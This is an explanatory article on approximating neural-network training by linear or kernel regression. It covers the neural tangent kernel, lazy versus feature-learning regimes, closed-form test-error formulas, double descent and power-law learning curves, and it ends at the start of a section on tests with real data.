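# Linear-regression approximations of neural-network training: how well they predict test error, and where they fail

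## How training a neural network can be treated as linear regression

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. This is usually done by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on the examples and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. In practice, people care about the test error, which is the error on examples not used in training. For most networks, nobody can calculate the test error beforehand, so people train the network and measure it.

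Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of known quantities to data, is far better understood than neural-network training. Its best weights have an exact formula, and statisticians can work out its average test error. Research that took off in 2018 showed that, under some conditions, a network behaves throughout training almost exactly like a linear regression with one feature for each parameter, so regression theory can be used to calculate the network's training and test error. Very wide networks of certain kinds meet those conditions, but many networks in use meet them only partly or not at all, and researchers disagree about how much of those networks' behaviour the regression approximation describes.

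### Regression on fixed features

Take n training examples, each an input x_j with a label y_j, and p features. A feature is a fixed function of the input, and φ(x) stands for the list of all p feature values at x. Linear regression predicts φ(x)·β, the sum of the features weighted by a list of coefficients β. The word "linear" refers to β alone; the features may bend with x in any way. The training loss is the mean squared error on the n examples,

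(1/n) Σ_j (y_j − φ(x_j)·β)²,

and the test error, or test loss, is the average of the same squared difference over new examples from the same source. Noise in the labels puts a floor under the test error. What lies above the floor is the excess error, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, call the excess risk.

Ridge regression discourages large coefficients by minimising Σ_j (y_j − φ(x_j)·β)² + δ‖β‖², where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and δ is the ridge penalty. (Misiakiewicz and Montanari divide the first term by n, so their penalty equals δ/n.) With no penalty and more features than examples, infinitely many choices of β usually fit the training data perfectly. As δ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the one with the smallest ‖β‖, called the minimum-norm solution. If the only training example has features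 (3, 4) and label 25, every β on the line 3β₁ + 4β₂ = 25 has zero training loss, and the minimum-norm solution is β = (3, 4).

Gradient descent from β = 0 ends at the same point without a penalty. Each step is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature lists, here a multiple of (3, 4), so β can only move in that direction until it reaches the line.

Ridge and minimum-norm predictions depend on the features only through their inner products, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), which are called the kernel. Let K also be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, y the vector of labels, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. The ridge prediction at x is then k(x)·(K + δI)⁻¹y, where δ is the ridge penalty and I is the identity matrix. This form, called kernel regression, is convenient when there are millions of features (p) but only thousands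 of training inputs (n).

### Expanding a network in its parameters

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and θ₀ for their values before training. The first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀ is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the p parameters. This is the linearised network, and training it on squared error is a linear regression. The features are the p derivatives at θ₀, the coefficients are the changes in the parameters, and the labels are the amounts by which the untrained network misses its targets.

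The linearised network is still nonlinear in its input x. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, contrast it with deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Deep linear networks are linear in the input but nonlinear in the parameters, because the parameters of successive layers are multiplied together.

A network with two parameters shows what the expansion keeps and what it drops. Let f(x; a, b) = a·max(0, x + b). Its one hidden neuron outputs zero for inputs below −b and rises in a straight line above that hinge. Start from a = 1 and b = 1, and call the changes during training Δa and Δb. For inputs above −1 (and, in the real network, above its moved hinge too),

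real network: (1 + Δa)(x + 1 + Δb)
linearised network: (x + 1) + Δa(x + 1) + Δb

The linearised network omits the product Δa·Δb. When both changes are 0.1, the original network outputs 2.31 at x = 1 and the linearised network outputs 2.30. When both are 1, the outputs are 6 and 5. Making the changes ten times larger makes the difference between the outputs a hundred times larger.

Linearisation also keeps the hinge at −1, whereas changing b moves the hinge in the real network. Suppose the training labels are 1.5 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The linearised network fits both exactly with Δa = −0.5 and Δb = 1. The real network fits both exactly with a = 0.5 and b = 3, which puts its hinge at −3. Above x = −1, both trained functions are the line 0.5x + 1.5, but at the test point x = −2 the real network outputs 0.5 and the linearised one outputs 0.

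### Training, one mode at a time

The linearised network has the kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For the two-parameter network, it equals (x + 1)(x′ + 1) + 1 when both inputs are above −1, and 0 otherwise.

The kernel fixes the course of training. Consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the training loss (the half only removes a factor of two). The parameters move at the rate (1/n) Σ_j (y_j − f_lin(x_j))∇f(x_j; θ₀). Taking the inner product with the derivatives at another training input x_k gives the rate at which the output there changes: (1/n) Σ_j K(x_k, x_j)(y_j − f_lin(x_j)). An error on one example therefore changes the output on every other, in proportion to the kernel between them. If e(t) is the list of n training errors at time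 t, then

de/dt = −(K/n) e.

Since K is symmetric, K/n has n perpendicular eigenvectors. Let λ_i be the i-th eigenvalue, from largest to smallest, and e_i the part of the error that lies along the i-th eigenvector. The equation splits into n separate ones, each with the solution

e_i(t) = e_i(0) exp(−λ_i t).

The training loss is the sum of (1/n) e_i(0)² exp(−2λ_i t) over all modes. As the training set grows, the leading λ_i converge to eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs, and each mode becomes a function of x, called an eigenmode.

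In the two-example problem, K has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), which gives λ₁ = 3.43 and λ₂ = 0.073. The fast mode moves both outputs in the same direction, while the slow mode raises one and lowers the other. By t = 10, the error in the fast mode has vanished but 48% of the slow mode's error remains, so the outputs are 1.33 and 2.11, against labels of 1.5 and 2. The unfinished training has a larger effect on distant inputs. At x = 5, the linearised network outputs 5.24 at t = 10 and 4 once training is complete.

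Real data have the same uneven spectrum. For 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode is nearly a constant function. Error in the second mode takes about 42 times as long to shrink by any given factor as error in the first.

Letting t go to infinity gives the fully trained linearised network:

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)·K⁻¹(y − f₀),

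where f₀(x) is the output before training and the f₀ in the bracket lists its values at the training inputs. This is kernel regression with δ = 0, applied to what the untrained network got wrong. The random starting function leaves a trace in the answer. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that across random starts the predictions of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian distribution around the plain kernel-regression answer, and derived its variance. Experimenters can remove the trace by subtracting f₀ from the output.

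Stopping early resembles a ridge penalty. At time t, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of mode i, whereas ridge regression fits a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n). Both leave modes with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, with about the same cut-off when δ/n = 1/t. Gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, and each step multiplies the error in mode i by 1 − ηλ_i. The top mode diverges if η exceeds 2/λ₁, so a mode with a small eigenvalue needs on the order of λ₁/λ_i steps even with the best η.

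### Why some networks stay close to their linearisation

These results are exact for the linearised network. They hold for the real network only if the derivatives ∇f(x; θ), and therefore the kernel, stay near their starting values. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and stays there during training. This function is called the infinite-width NTK, while the empirical NTK is the kernel of one actual network with its own random weights. Lee and colleagues showed that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the outputs of a network of finite width m and of its linearised copy stay within a constant times 1/√m of each other throughout training.

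A network with one hidden layer shows where the 1/√m comes from. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) analyzes f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i x), with fixed random signs v_i, trainable weights w_i and a smooth activation function σ. Suppose m is 10,000, and ignore constants of order one. To move the output by 1, each weight must move by about 0.01. Each weight then contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 through its first derivative, and the 10,000 contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to 1. Each weight also contributes 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.000001 through its second derivative, which makes at most 0.01 in total. In practice the random signs cancel most of that. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) estimates a second-order term of order 1/m after a gradient step, or 0.0001 in this example.

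Liu and colleagues argue that a wide network becomes nearly linear in its parameters because its curvature shrinks as width grows. The usual explanation, that the weights barely move, depends on how movement is measured. If each of 10,000 weights moves by 0.01, the weight vector as a whole moves a distance of 1, and this total distance does not shrink with width. Whether the curvature shrinks depends on the network's structure. If the output passes through a nonlinear function, or one layer is a narrow bottleneck, the network generally does not become linear in its parameters, even when every other layer is very wide.

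Scaling up a model's output can have the same effect as width. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that almost any parametric model trains like its linearisation if its initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large constant s. The parameters then need to move only about 1/s as far, so the first-order change in the output keeps its size, while the second-order change falls to s × (1/s)² = 1/s of its former size. In the two-parameter network, training f₀ + s(f − f₀) with s = 100 on the same two labels gives a = 0.995 and b = 1.010. The hinge moves only to −1.01, and the trained function differs from the linearised one only between −1.01 and −1.

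The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the number of training examples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a sufficient condition for a network to have an exact fit near the linearised solution. Over the distance from θ₀ to that solution, the table of derivatives at the training inputs must change by no more than a quarter of its smallest singular value, which is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of K. Adding examples never shortens that distance and, while n stays below p, never raises that singular value. So a network that is nearly linear on a few hundred examples may not be on fifty thousand at the same width. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between the network and its linear approximation grew with the dataset and shrank with the width.

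### What changes when a network learns features

Chizat and colleagues introduced the term lazy training for training in which the loss falls substantially while the derivatives hardly change. The opposite case is called feature learning, or the rich regime. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines learning as lazy if the NTK stays constant and rich if it changes.

In the two-parameter network, feature learning is the movement of the hinge. Before training, the kernel between the inputs −2 and 0 is 0, so the example at 0 has no effect on the output at −2. Fitting the labels moves the hinge, and with the trained values a = 0.5 and b = 3 the kernel between these inputs is 3.25. In a large network, the eigenvalues and eigenmodes also shift during training in a way that depends on the labels. As a result, exp(−λ_i t) with a constant λ_i no longer describes the decay, and k(x)·K⁻¹y with the initial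 kernel no longer gives the end point.

Karkada places training regimes on a scale from r = 0 to r = ½, where a gradient step moves the list of hidden activations by a distance of order m^r. The second-order term is then of order m^(2r−1) relative to the first-order term. At infinite width this ratio vanishes for every r below ½, and only r = ½, the scaling rule known as μP, gives feature learning. At finite width the change from lazy training to feature learning is gradual. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied the output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude and found the border between the two regimes at a multiplier proportional to 1/√m. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise describe a crossover, and add that whether a sharp transition exists depends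 on the model.

Feature learning often reduces the amount of data a network needs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that lazy networks, when judging whether two inputs were the same or different, relied on statistical associations that took a lot of training data to learn. More generally, Simon and colleagues say the linearised theory often overestimates how much data networks need. But in tests by Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks on image datasets generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better with feature learning.

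### Three things called a linear approximation

Researchers use the phrase for three procedures that demand different amounts of information and prove different things when they succeed.

The expansion derived above is taken at initialisation. Its features don't depend on the labels, so it can predict the result of a training run before the run happens. Fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already learned from other data, can be treated the same way, with the pretrained parameters as θ₀. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that language models stay nearly linear during fine-tuning, which is plausible if most of the feature learning has already happened.

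Another procedure computes the kernel of the trained network and uses it for the regression. If the regression's predictions match the network's, the final features suffice to explain the final predictions, but this does not show that those features could have been predicted before training. Using the trained kernel also complicates the usual test-error formulas, because that kernel already contains information about the labels that the regression fits.

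The loosest procedure assumes a regression with a convenient spectrum, such as eigenvalues that fall as a power of their index i, instead of computing the network's kernel. It chooses the constants so that the predicted loss curve fits measured losses. It is the only one of the three procedures that takes little compute at the scale of large language models. Because it has several free constants, agreement with the fitted losses is weak evidence for the approximation, and the curve has to be tested on losses not used in the fit.

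### Where a prediction can fail

Suppose a formula for the test error of regression disagrees with the measured test error of a network after T training steps. Call the two numbers E_formula and E_net(T). Two further quantities lie between them: E_reg, the test error of the exact regression solution on the same training data, and E_reg(T), the test error of the same regression after the same optimiser has run for T steps. The disagreement is then a sum of three parts:

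E_net(T) − E_formula = [E_reg − E_formula] + [E_reg(T) − E_reg] + [E_net(T) − E_reg(T)]

The first bracket is the formula error, the difference between the test error predicted by a closed-form expression and the regression's actual test error. The two can differ because the expression relies on assumptions about the features and averages over random training sets. This error can be measured without training a network, by solving the regression exactly and comparing its test error with the prediction.

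The middle bracket is the optimisation error. The theory usually describes the end of training, but a mode with a tiny eigenvalue may still be far from converged when the optimiser stops. A training loss well above its attainable minimum is a sign of this. Stopping early can raise or lower test error. It acts like a ridge penalty, so it may help when the labels are noisy.

The last bracket is the linearisation error, which comes from replacing the network by its expansion. Training the network and its expansion for the same number of steps on the same data isolates this error.

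Linearisation error and optimisation error are easy to confuse. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened version of the image classifier VGG-11 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, once normally and once in the linearised regime. Test accuracy was 89.7% for the normal network and 61.7% for the linearised one. The linearised network reached only 61.0% on its own training images, although it had more than enough parameters to fit them. The researchers traced this to a badly conditioned problem, one with a very wide spread of eigenvalues. They also cite a linearised network of a different design, built to avoid the poor conditioning, that reached 77.4% on test images. Some of the 28-point gap therefore comes from poor optimisation, but the two linearised networks differ too much in design to tell how much.

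The errors can also cancel, so a formula can match a network for the wrong reasons. The risk is greatest for a regression with fitted constants, because there is no kernel from which to compute E_reg and the constants can absorb all three errors.

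## What the theory predicts for training and test error

Physicists and statisticians have independently derived the same closed-form expression for the test error of ridge regression. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews it and lists more than ten derivations. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 2001 paper by the physicist Peter Sollich. The previous section's E_formula is the value this expression gives. Calculating it requires the eigenvalues of the kernel, how the target function divides among the eigenmodes, and the noise level.

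From here on, λ_i is the eigenvalue of mode i over the whole distribution of inputs, not over the training set. We scale each eigenmode to have mean square 1 and write the target function as a sum of eigenmodes with coefficients v_i. The target's weight in mode i is v_i², and the weights add up to the target's mean square. The label noise has variance σ².

The form of a mode depends on the kernel and the data. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, study kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, such as the infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network. On Gaussian data, the eigenmodes of these kernels are close to polynomials in the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary. A mode's eigenvalue is roughly the product of the variances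 of the components in it, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. If two components have variances 0.5 and 0.1 and the constants all equal 1, the linear, quadratic and cubic modes of the first component have eigenvalues 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the linear mode of the second has eigenvalue 0.1. A regression with this kernel therefore learns the cubic mode of the first component before the linear mode of the second.

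### A cut-off that moves with the training set

The theory sums up the effect of a finite training set in one number, κ, the positive solution of

1 = (δ/n)/κ + (1/n) Σ_i λ_i/(κ + λ_i).

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, call κ the effective regularisation. Their penalty, like Misiakiewicz and Montanari's, equals δ/n. The right-hand side falls steadily as κ grows, so the equation has only one solution, which bisection finds quickly.

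Simon, Dickens and colleagues call the fraction L_i = λ_i/(κ + λ_i), which lies between 0 and 1, the learnability of mode i. Averaged over training sets, the regression recovers the fraction L_i of the target's coefficient v_i. The previous section gave a similar fraction, λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n), for how closely ridge regression fits each mode of the training labels. On new inputs, κ replaces δ/n and is always larger.

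κ therefore works as a cut-off. A mode with an eigenvalue ten times κ has a learnability of 0.91, and a mode with an eigenvalue a tenth of κ has 0.09. Adding examples lowers κ and moves the cut-off to smaller eigenvalues. Take λ_i = 1/i² and no ridge. With 100 examples κ is about 0.00024, so mode 64 is half learned, mode 10 has a learnability of 0.98 and mode 200 has 0.09. With 1,000 examples the half-learned mode is number 637, and the learnability of mode 200 has risen to 0.91.

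Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) showed in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* that one more example reduces the error by a larger percentage in modes with larger eigenvalues. When the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions, many modes share each eigenvalue and learning happens in stages. Learning linear functions takes on the order of d examples, quadratic ones d² and cubic ones d³. For d = 100, there are 100 linear modes, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones.

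Regression with no explicit penalty can also behave as if it had one, because small eigenvalues enter the equation in the same way as the ridge. A mode with an eigenvalue far below κ contributes about λ_i/κ to the sum over modes. Together, such modes contribute about the sum of their eigenvalues divided by κ, which has the same form as the ridge term δ/κ. A long tail of small eigenvalues therefore acts like a ridge equal to their sum.

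### The formulas for test and training error

Given κ, the predicted errors are

test error = n (∂κ/∂δ) × [ Σ_i κ² v_i²/(κ + λ_i)² + σ² ]

training error = (δ/(nκ))² × test error.

This test error includes the noise in the test labels, so subtracting σ² gives the excess error. Inside the bracket, κ²/(κ + λ_i)² equals (1 − L_i)², the squared fraction of mode i that the regression misses. Each mode therefore contributes between zero, if it is fully learned, and its whole weight v_i², if it is not learned at all. Noise has the same effect as an unlearnable mode of weight σ². Wei and colleagues make this exact by adding an extra input feature that carries the noise and letting its eigenvalue shrink to zero while its coefficient grows.

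Differentiating the κ equation turns the factor in front into

n (∂κ/∂δ) = n/(n − Σ_i L_i²).

Simon, Dickens and colleagues use the term "overfitting coefficient" for the test error of a regression trained on pure noise of variance 1. It exceeds 1 whenever there is any training data, because the model fits some of the noise, which adds error on new inputs. It does not depend on the target function.

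With no ridge and n below p, δ is zero while κ is positive, so the training error is zero. With a ridge, the ratio of training to test error depends only on δ, n and κ, and κ can be estimated from the training kernel matrix. Dividing the training error by this ratio therefore estimates the test error without knowing the target function. This estimate is called generalised cross-validation (GCV).

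### Why the formulas hold

Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so without label noise the learned coefficients equal a matrix T times the target's coefficients. T depends on the kernel and the training inputs but not on the target. Simon, Dickens and colleagues find the average of T by assuming that the values of the modes at the training inputs behave like independent Gaussian random numbers.

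1. Flipping the sign of one mode at every training input leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries of T for that mode. Those entries must therefore average to zero.
2. Separating mode i from the others with a standard matrix identity shows that the diagonal entry T_ii has the form λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), where κ_i depends on the other modes and the training inputs but not on λ_i.
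3. With many modes, κ_i barely changes from one training set to the next, and adding or removing a single mode barely changes it either. All modes therefore share nearly the same value, κ.
4. The diagonal entries of T add up to the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹. Without a ridge this is the trace of the identity matrix, which is n. With a ridge it falls short of n by about δ/κ. Setting the sum of the learnabilities equal to n − δ/κ gives the κ equation.

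The overfitting coefficient arises because test error feeds back into itself. Let E be the test error and B the bracket in the test-error formula. The regression's errors on its targets act like label noise of variance E, which gives the learned coefficient of mode i a random error with variance L_i²E/n. These random errors add to the test error, so E = B + E Σ L_i²/n. Solving for E gives E = B × n/(n − Σ L_i²).

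The training formula follows from a known leave-one-out identity. If ridge regression is fitted without example j, its error on j equals the ordinary training error on j divided by δ[(K + δI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ. This is a test error because the fit did not use example j. The diagonal entries of (K + δI)⁻¹ average about 1/(nκ), so each training error is about δ/(nκ) times the corresponding test error.

Bordelon and colleagues derived the same result in two other ways. They tracked how the average solution changes as examples are added one at a time, then treated n as continuous and solved the resulting differential equation. They also applied the replica method, a technique physicists use to average over random systems.

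### What the derivation assumes

Real eigenmodes depend on one another. For inputs on a circle, two of the modes are cos θ and cos 2θ, and cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so either mode's value limits the other's. The theory assumes that with enough modes this dependence averages out of the sums it relies on. Wei and colleagues express this requirement as a condition on random matrices called the local Marchenko–Pastur law. Roughly, under this law, a ridge δ/n applied to the training sample has the same effect as a ridge κ applied to the whole distribution. Mathematicians have proved the law for features that are linear combinations of independent variables, and they expect it to hold much more widely. Simon, Dickens and colleagues cite work showing that the assumption fails somewhat for noisy, low-dimensional data.

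*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves that, at finite n, the gap between actual and predicted test error is at most a multiple of the predicted error. Such guarantees are weakest with no ridge, which matters for neural networks because a fully trained linearised network is a regression with no ridge. Simon, Dickens and colleagues note that one earlier set of bounds diverges as the ridge goes to zero. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, add that it is unclear whether the limits of zero ridge and infinitely many modes can be taken in either order.

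### Equal eigenvalues and the peak at n = p

The formulas are easiest to check when all p eigenvalues equal 1. With no ridge and n below p, the κ equation gives κ = p/n − 1, so every mode has learnability n/p. For n above p, κ is zero and every learnability is 1. Atanasov and colleagues work out the errors for this case:

excess error = (1 − n/p) × (total signal) + σ² n/(p − n) for n < p

excess error = σ² p/(n − p) for n > p.

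The total signal is the sum of the v_i². When n < p, the minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. On average this space contains a fraction n/p of the total signal, and the solution misses the rest. The noise term grows as n approaches p from either side.

Set p = 100, total signal 1 and σ² = 0.25. A model that always outputs zero then has an excess error of 1.

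| Examples n | Excess error, no ridge | Excess error, δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 110 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

Without a ridge, the test error falls until n = 50, climbs to a peak at n = p and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Collecting more data can therefore make this model worse. Starting from 50 examples, it takes 134 to get a lower error. Atanasov and colleagues simulated the equal-eigenvalue case at the same noise level with a tiny ridge, averaging over 20 random training sets, and the measured errors agreed closely with the theory.

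The formula is not exact with only 100 modes. For Gaussian features, a classical result gives the exact average above the threshold as σ² p/(n − p − 1). At n = 200 the exact average is 0.253 and the formula predicts 0.250, but at n = 110 the values are 2.78 and 2.50. This formula error is largest near the peak.

The simplest case of the peak in test error has one feature and one example. The fitted coefficient is y/x, which equals the true coefficient plus the noise divided by x. When x is close to zero, the noise term is very large, and the squared error averaged over Gaussian x is infinite. With 100 features and 100 examples, the training inputs usually hardly vary along some direction in feature space, so fitting the labels exactly means dividing the noise in that direction by a very small number. The noise is amplified less when there are fewer examples than features, because the minimum-norm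 rule picks an exact fit with small coefficients, or when there are many more examples than features, because the inputs vary enough in every direction.

The peak comes from the formula's overfitting coefficient, n/(n − Σ L_i²). At n = p every learnability is 1, so the denominator is zero. The coefficient is also large whenever nearly all the learnability is concentrated in about n modes, which happens when the eigenvalues drop sharply near index n. Gradient descent is slowest near the peak, because the training kernel has very small eigenvalues there. A later section covers what happens when training stops before reaching the peak.

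A ridge removes the peak because κ cannot fall below δ/n, so every learnability stays below 1 and the denominator stays positive. In the example, δ = 25 is the best ridge at every n, because when all eigenvalues equal 1 the best value is σ²p divided by the total signal. At n = 100, this ridge gives κ = 0.64, a learnability of 0.61 for every mode, a test error of 0.64 (including noise), and a training error of 0.10. With this ridge, the excess error falls with each added example.

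Setting σ² to zero also removes the peak in this example, but the error can peak without label noise when the eigenvalues are unequal. Atanasov and colleagues give a case with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1, 100 modes of eigenvalue 0.01 and 10,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.00001, with most of the target in the last group. The error rises near n = 10 and again near n = 100, about where the training set is large enough to learn one group but not the next. The part of the target in the unlearned groups acts as noise.

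The total error can also rise over the first few training examples, well before any threshold, if the target lies mostly in modes with small eigenvalues. The section on small training sets discusses this further.

### Power-law learning curves

Many measured learning curves are close to power laws, with test error falling as n^(−α). The formulas produce such curves when the eigenvalues and target weights also follow power laws, for example when λ_i = i^(−a) and v_i² = i^(−b) with a and b above 1, there is no ridge or noise, and n is far below p.

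The learnability of mode i, 1/(1 + κ i^a), depends only on the ratio of i to κ^(−1/a), the index at which a mode is half learned. The sum of the learnabilities is therefore proportional to κ^(−1/a). This sum must equal n, so κ falls as n^(−a) and the half-learned index grows in proportion to n.

Modes beyond the cut-off stay unlearned, and their total weight, the sum of i^(−b) for i above n, falls as n^(−(b−1)). Modes below the cut-off are not learned perfectly either. Mode i keeps a squared error of about (κ/λ_i)² v_i², which is proportional to n^(−2a) i^(2a−b). If b is less than 2a + 1, the modes near the cut-off dominate the sum of these errors, and they too give n^(−(b−1)). If b is larger, the first few modes dominate and the total falls as n^(−2a). The overfitting coefficient tends to a constant, a, so it does not affect the slope. The data-scaling exponent is

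α = min(b − 1, 2a).

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) derive the same exponent in a different notation in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, and their simulations on synthetic data match it. In most cases, the slope depends on how the target's weight is spread over the modes. The eigenvalues set the order in which the regression learns the modes, and their decay rate limits the slope only when the target is so concentrated in the leading modes that the small errors remaining there make up most of the test error.

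*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) approximates the test error by the target's weight beyond the first n modes. With a = b = 2, this gives about 1/n, while the full formula gives about 2.47/n. The approximation falls with n at the right rate but is too small by a factor of about 2.5. The overfitting coefficient of 2 accounts for part of the gap, and modes that are only partly learned account for the rest.

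These results all assume that n is well below p. As n approaches p with no ridge, κ drops to zero and the peak returns. Atanasov and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues fall slowly, with a ≤ 1, κ depends on p even when n is much smaller than p, and the overfitting coefficient grows with n instead of staying constant.

### How noise changes the slope

Noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the overfitting coefficient to the test error. With power-law eigenvalues and no ridge, the coefficient tends to the exponent a, so the noise contributes aσ². Since σ² of this is unavoidable, the excess error levels off at (a − 1)σ². *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) calls this tempered overfitting. It calls overfitting benign if the excess error goes to zero despite an exact fit to noisy labels, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit.

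*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a test for whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic. Let r_k be the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them, which is roughly the number of modes in the tail. As k grows, overfitting is benign if k/r_k goes to zero, tempered if it converges to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. For λ_i = i^(−a), k/r_k converges to a − 1, the same number that multiplies σ² in the plateau. For eigenvalues that fall exponentially, r_k stays constant, so k/r_k grows without limit and overfitting is catastrophic. A long, flat tail is safest because the regression can spread the noise over many modes, each of which has little effect on new inputs.

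A ridge that changes with n removes the plateau, but the curve is still less steep than without noise. Suppose the ridge is large enough to set the cut-off, so that κ is about δ/n and the regression learns m = κ^(−1/a) modes. The unlearned part of the target costs about m^(−α), and fitting noise in m modes costs about σ²m/n. Learning more modes lowers one cost and raises the other. The sum is smallest when the two are about equal, which gives m proportional to (n/σ²)^(1/(1+α)) and an excess error that falls as

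n^(−α/(1+α)).

An exponent of 1 becomes 1/2, while an exponent of 0.2 becomes 0.17, a change that would be hard to see in measured data.

With a = b = 2 again and σ² = 0.01, the excess error with no ridge is about 0.035 at n = 100 and 0.0102 at n = 10,000, close to its plateau of 0.01. With the best ridge, it is about 0.0017 at n = 10,000 and 0.00016 at n = 1,000,000, so the hundredfold increase in data divides the error by about 11. Without noise, it would divide the error by 100.

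The change of slope comes late if the noise is small. Cui and colleagues calculate that noise starts to matter at around n = σ^(−2/α). With α = 0.5, this is 10,000 examples for σ² = 0.01 and 100 million for σ² = 0.0001. Their work resolved an apparent contradiction. Classical statistical analyses gave the exponent α/(1+α) for noisy data with a tuned ridge, while newer papers reported the steeper exponent α, with supporting experiments. Cui and colleagues showed that the newer papers had studied noiseless data, and that a single learning curve can pass from the steep slope to the shallow one.

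A ridge can also increase test error. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) finds that if the target weights follow a power law and noise is not the main source of error, reaching the lowest test error may require fitting the training data exactly. Even without noise, keeping the ridge δ fixed as n grows makes test error fall more slowly. Once n is large, κ falls only as δ/n instead of n^(−a), and the exponent of the test-error curve drops from α to α/a.

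### Learnability is conserved

The sum of the learnabilities does not depend on the approximations above. Simon, Dickens and colleagues define the learnability of a function with mean square 1 as the average, over inputs, of the function times the regression's prediction after training on that function's values. The L_i in the formulas is the learnability of eigenmode i, averaged over training sets. They prove that with no ridge, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions sum to exactly n for every training set on which the kernel matrix is invertible. With a ridge, the sum is less than n. The proof is the trace calculation in step 4 of the derivation, which requires no random-matrix assumption.

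They illustrated the law with 10 points on a circle, where a rotation-invariant kernel has 10 eigenmodes. They trained on n of the points with each mode in turn as the target and measured that mode's learnability. The 10 learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks trained by gradient descent.

No kernel can therefore do well on every target. Raising one eigenvalue can only raise the learnability of its own mode and lower that of the others. In the earlier example of 100 equal modes with 50 examples, σ² = 0.25 and no ridge, every mode has learnability 0.5 and the excess error is 0.75. If the eigenvalues of 10 modes are made so large that the regression learns these modes completely, they use up 10 of the 50 units of learnability, and the other 90 modes share the remaining 40, or 0.44 each. The excess error then falls to 0.31 if the target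 lies entirely in the 10 modes, but rises to 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero, if it lies entirely in the other 90.

New examples add learnability mainly to modes that are already partly learned. Each example adds one unit of learnability in total if there is no ridge, and mode i receives a share proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), which is largest for modes near the cut-off. A mode far below the cut-off gains almost nothing until κ falls to its eigenvalue.

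The law also gives lower limits on the data needed for some tasks. In the parity problem, the input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the target is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of +1s is even or odd. For odd d and any rotation-invariant kernel, which includes the NTK of a fully connected network, Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a group of 2^(d−1) modes. Its learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), and its test error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². For d = 21, reducing the error to a quarter of its starting value takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

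## Tests of the formulas on regressions with real data

Several groups have compared the formulas with exactly solved kernel regressions on real data, a design that isolates the formula error, E_reg − E_formula.

The derivation assumes independent Gaussian modes, which no real dataset has, so if the formulas match regressions on images, the assumption causes little error there. These tests cannot show that a network behaves like the regression, even when the kernel comes from a network.

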